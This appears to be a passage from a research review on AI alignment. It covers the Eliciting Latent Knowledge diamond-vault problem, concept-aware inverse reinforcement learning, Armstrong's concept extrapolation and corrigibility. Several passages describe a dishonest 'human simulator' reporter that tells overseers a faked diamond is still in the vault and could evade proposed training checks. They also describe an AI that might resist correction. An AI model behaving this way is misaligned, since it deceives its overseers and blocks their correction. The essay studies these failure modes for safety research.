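People could reject plans that only look good themselves if they could find out what each plan would do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Part of it predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake while the video still looks perfect.

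To predict that video, the AI presumably has to represent the swap somewhere in its internal numbers. Developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses those numbers to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer. But two very different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One, a direct translator, converts the AI's information into human terms, for example by finding the diamond's position and checking whether it is inside the vault. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video.

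| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | "No" | "No" |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | "No" | "Yes" |

Training covers only cases like the top two rows. The red rectangles and blue circles posed a similar problem, but a researcher could add a blue rectangle to the training data. Adding scenes that fool people is much harder, because people have to supply the right answers. If people mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator does better in training than the direct translator, because it copies their mistakes.

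One possible remedy is to favour the simpler reporter during training. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to convert the AI's concepts into human ones. But the more those concepts differ, the longer the translator has to be. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits. A penalty on length will favour a translator of 1 million bits but not one of 20 million. A large mismatch could therefore make training favour the human simulator.

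Christiano and colleagues also found ways a dishonest reporter could get around several other remedies, such as limiting its computation, though they thought limiting computation could still be promising. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using the AI's internal numbers as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video.

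These counterexamples don't show that a human simulator is likely, because Christiano and colleagues reject any method that fails in a single case they can imagine. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result, that training based only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof assumes that training doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, so an inductive bias towards honest answers could still lead to an honest system. It also assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which means the difficulty can arise without any concept mismatch.

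Some evidence from language models is encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers what a model believes about a case from many of its responses. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of that inferred belief, though weaker models did much worse. But a model could also do well on this measure by consistently responding as a person would. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under different levels of oversight, so that people can later ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. This seems sensible, but no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate correctly.

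### Why did Alice skip the bakery?

A system could also use people's behaviour to infer what they want. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for the rewards that would best explain someone's behaviour. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that this method can fail badly unless the system also considers the concepts the person is using.

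In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach through an unlocked building. But she treats every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues instead infer her preferences and her picture of the city together:

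P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Here ζ is the path she takes, R is the set of rewards she cares about, and T̃ is how she thinks the city works. The standard method uses the city's true layout in place of T̃.

The standard and joint methods were both tested on simulated walkers in simple mazes. In the hardest case, a walker who overlooked the shortcuts could reach her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 people judged the same paths, 70% got this case right, compared with 98–99% for the other three cases.

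The paper also gives an upper limit on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring the difference between the two pictures:

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the size of the largest reward, γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, and d measures the largest mismatch between the true layout and Alice's picture. If γ is 0.9 and R_max is 1, the limit on the loss is 90d. But total rewards then lie between −10 and 10, so the loss can't exceed 20, and the formula is uninformative once d is above about 0.22. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it doesn't show that the loss is usually large.

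These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The successful observer kept its own accurate map of the city and allowed for the possibility that Alice's was different, rather than adopting hers. It inferred her concepts and preferences at the same time, so it didn't need to align the concepts first. Alice may well have the concept *unlocked building* and not have noticed these unlocked buildings. The researchers had also told the observer which feature she might overlook, and they accept that real situations have countless such features.

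A later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), has a better example of a missing concept. An adult and a young child may both want equal shares of juice but disagree about how to divide it fairly, because the child judges the amount by its height in the glass. If the child told a robot to pour everyone the same amount, the robot would have to decide whether that meant the same height or the same volume.

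### When familiar features come apart

Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation is about choices like the robot's. In his AXRP interview, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of people. Pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and all the others have "sad". The AI can earn its reward by recognising either the faces or the words. Later it becomes able to change the words, so it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Armstrong calls this model splintering, because features that always occurred together no longer do.

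His remedy is for the AI to detect the split and generate several possible meanings of its reward. In this example it would produce both *smiling face* and *the word "happy"*, and a person could choose between them. His group published a test of this ability.

There can be very many candidates. In another of his examples, pictures show either one zero above another or one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also serve as a feature. New pictures help the AI choose among the candidates, even without labels. If some show a zero above a 1, the useful candidates are the top and bottom digits, but if the left and right halves of the digits vary separately, the AI needs different ones.

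Sometimes an old concept has more than one reasonable successor. *Temperature* once covered both how hot something is and how hot it feels, and physics and neuroscience have each taken over part of it. Moral concepts can change too. Armstrong sees a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote the phrase didn't intend that.

Armstrong also discusses a standard worry, that an AI trained on videos of happy people would fill the universe with such videos because they fit the training data perfectly. He strongly believes that *actual happy people* would also be fairly easy to find among the candidate concepts, because that concept explains the data far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He hasn't proved this, and he says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He can easily construct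 simple cases where it succeeds and others where it fails.

### Predict, ask and accept correction

An AI may not need to adopt human concepts as its own if it can predict how people use a word, ask when it is unsure, and accept correction. The actress in Yudkowsky and Soares's bar example can use the word *drunk* correctly while sober, and language models already use most ordinary words well. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, likewise describes alignment as a repeated, two-way process that needs regular monitoring throughout a system's life.

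In the plan search, about ten of the million plans are traps that score higher than the best good plan. If a person checks the highest-scoring plans first and can recognise a trap, she will typically reject about ten and accept the next one, without anyone having to improve the stand-in. But if the traps are like the fake diamond, she will approve the first one. Asking people therefore helps only as far as they can judge the plans, and an honest reporter would be most valuable where they can't.

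The system also needs a way to detect when it needs clarification. The standard method in the maze experiment was confident but wrong, so its confidence level would not have triggered a check with Alice. Generating several candidates, as Armstrong proposes, would help only if the right one is among them.

Another objection is that an AI could predict exactly what people would approve of and still pursue something else. One commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that he knows his neighbour would be very happy to receive $10,000 from him, but the neighbour can't make him want to hand over the money.

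The AI also has to aim to accept correction, or it might resist a correction that its stand-in scores badly. Researchers call an AI that lets people correct it corrigible. Wentworth's argument leaves room for what he lists as one of Yudkowsky's hopes, that corrigibility is such a natural concept that even a very alien AI could represent it faithfully. In a comment on the essay, however, Yudkowsky describes corrigibility as a heavily reflective concept, meaning that its boundaries depend partly on how the mind that holds it works.

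### How much mismatch is too much?

The evidence from networks suggests a partial mismatch, and Yudkowsky's comment on the essay is milder than his claim that AI is alien on a staggering scale. He wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI might have no concept of *easy to understand* and instead sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them. A cautious person might tell an AI to "show me only plans that are easy to understand", but in that case the instruction could be unreliable.

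The extreme form of Wentworth's argument fails if the mismatch is only partial, because some goals and instructions would still translate. David Jilk, another commenter, argues that total mismatch would also limit what an AI could do, since a system that couldn't understand human values couldn't understand human science books either and would have to develop science almost from scratch.

The selection problem still arises if even one important concept is slightly wrong in the cases a search reaches. People's concepts differ slightly from each other's too, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked why the differences between people and AI should be large enough to cause serious problems when those between people usually aren't. Part of the answer may be that a person carrying out a friend's instructions considers only a handful of plans, while an AI system might search through a million.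 Retraining on human judgments or coining a new word might correct a particular concept, but only after someone has found out which concept is wrong.

The claim that concepts must be aligned before values holds only in a weaker form. An AI needs a good model of the concepts that matter for the task, but it doesn't need our whole ontology. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal version of this condition for a method of learning from human feedback. Each feature in the person's ontology must equal a weighted sum of features in the AI's. An AI that described a gear by the sum and difference of its speed and temperature would meet this condition, and it could have any number of other concepts that people lack. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas, for example, needn't stop it from representing *checkmate*.

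Asking and correcting should also work under partial mismatch, as long as the question is about something both sides can represent and people can check. The outcome is less clear when the AI has no counterpart for the concept in the question, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be in that case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises a related problem. It defines dishonesty as stating something the system takes to be false, and researchers can't apply that definition if they can't tell what a system takes to be true.
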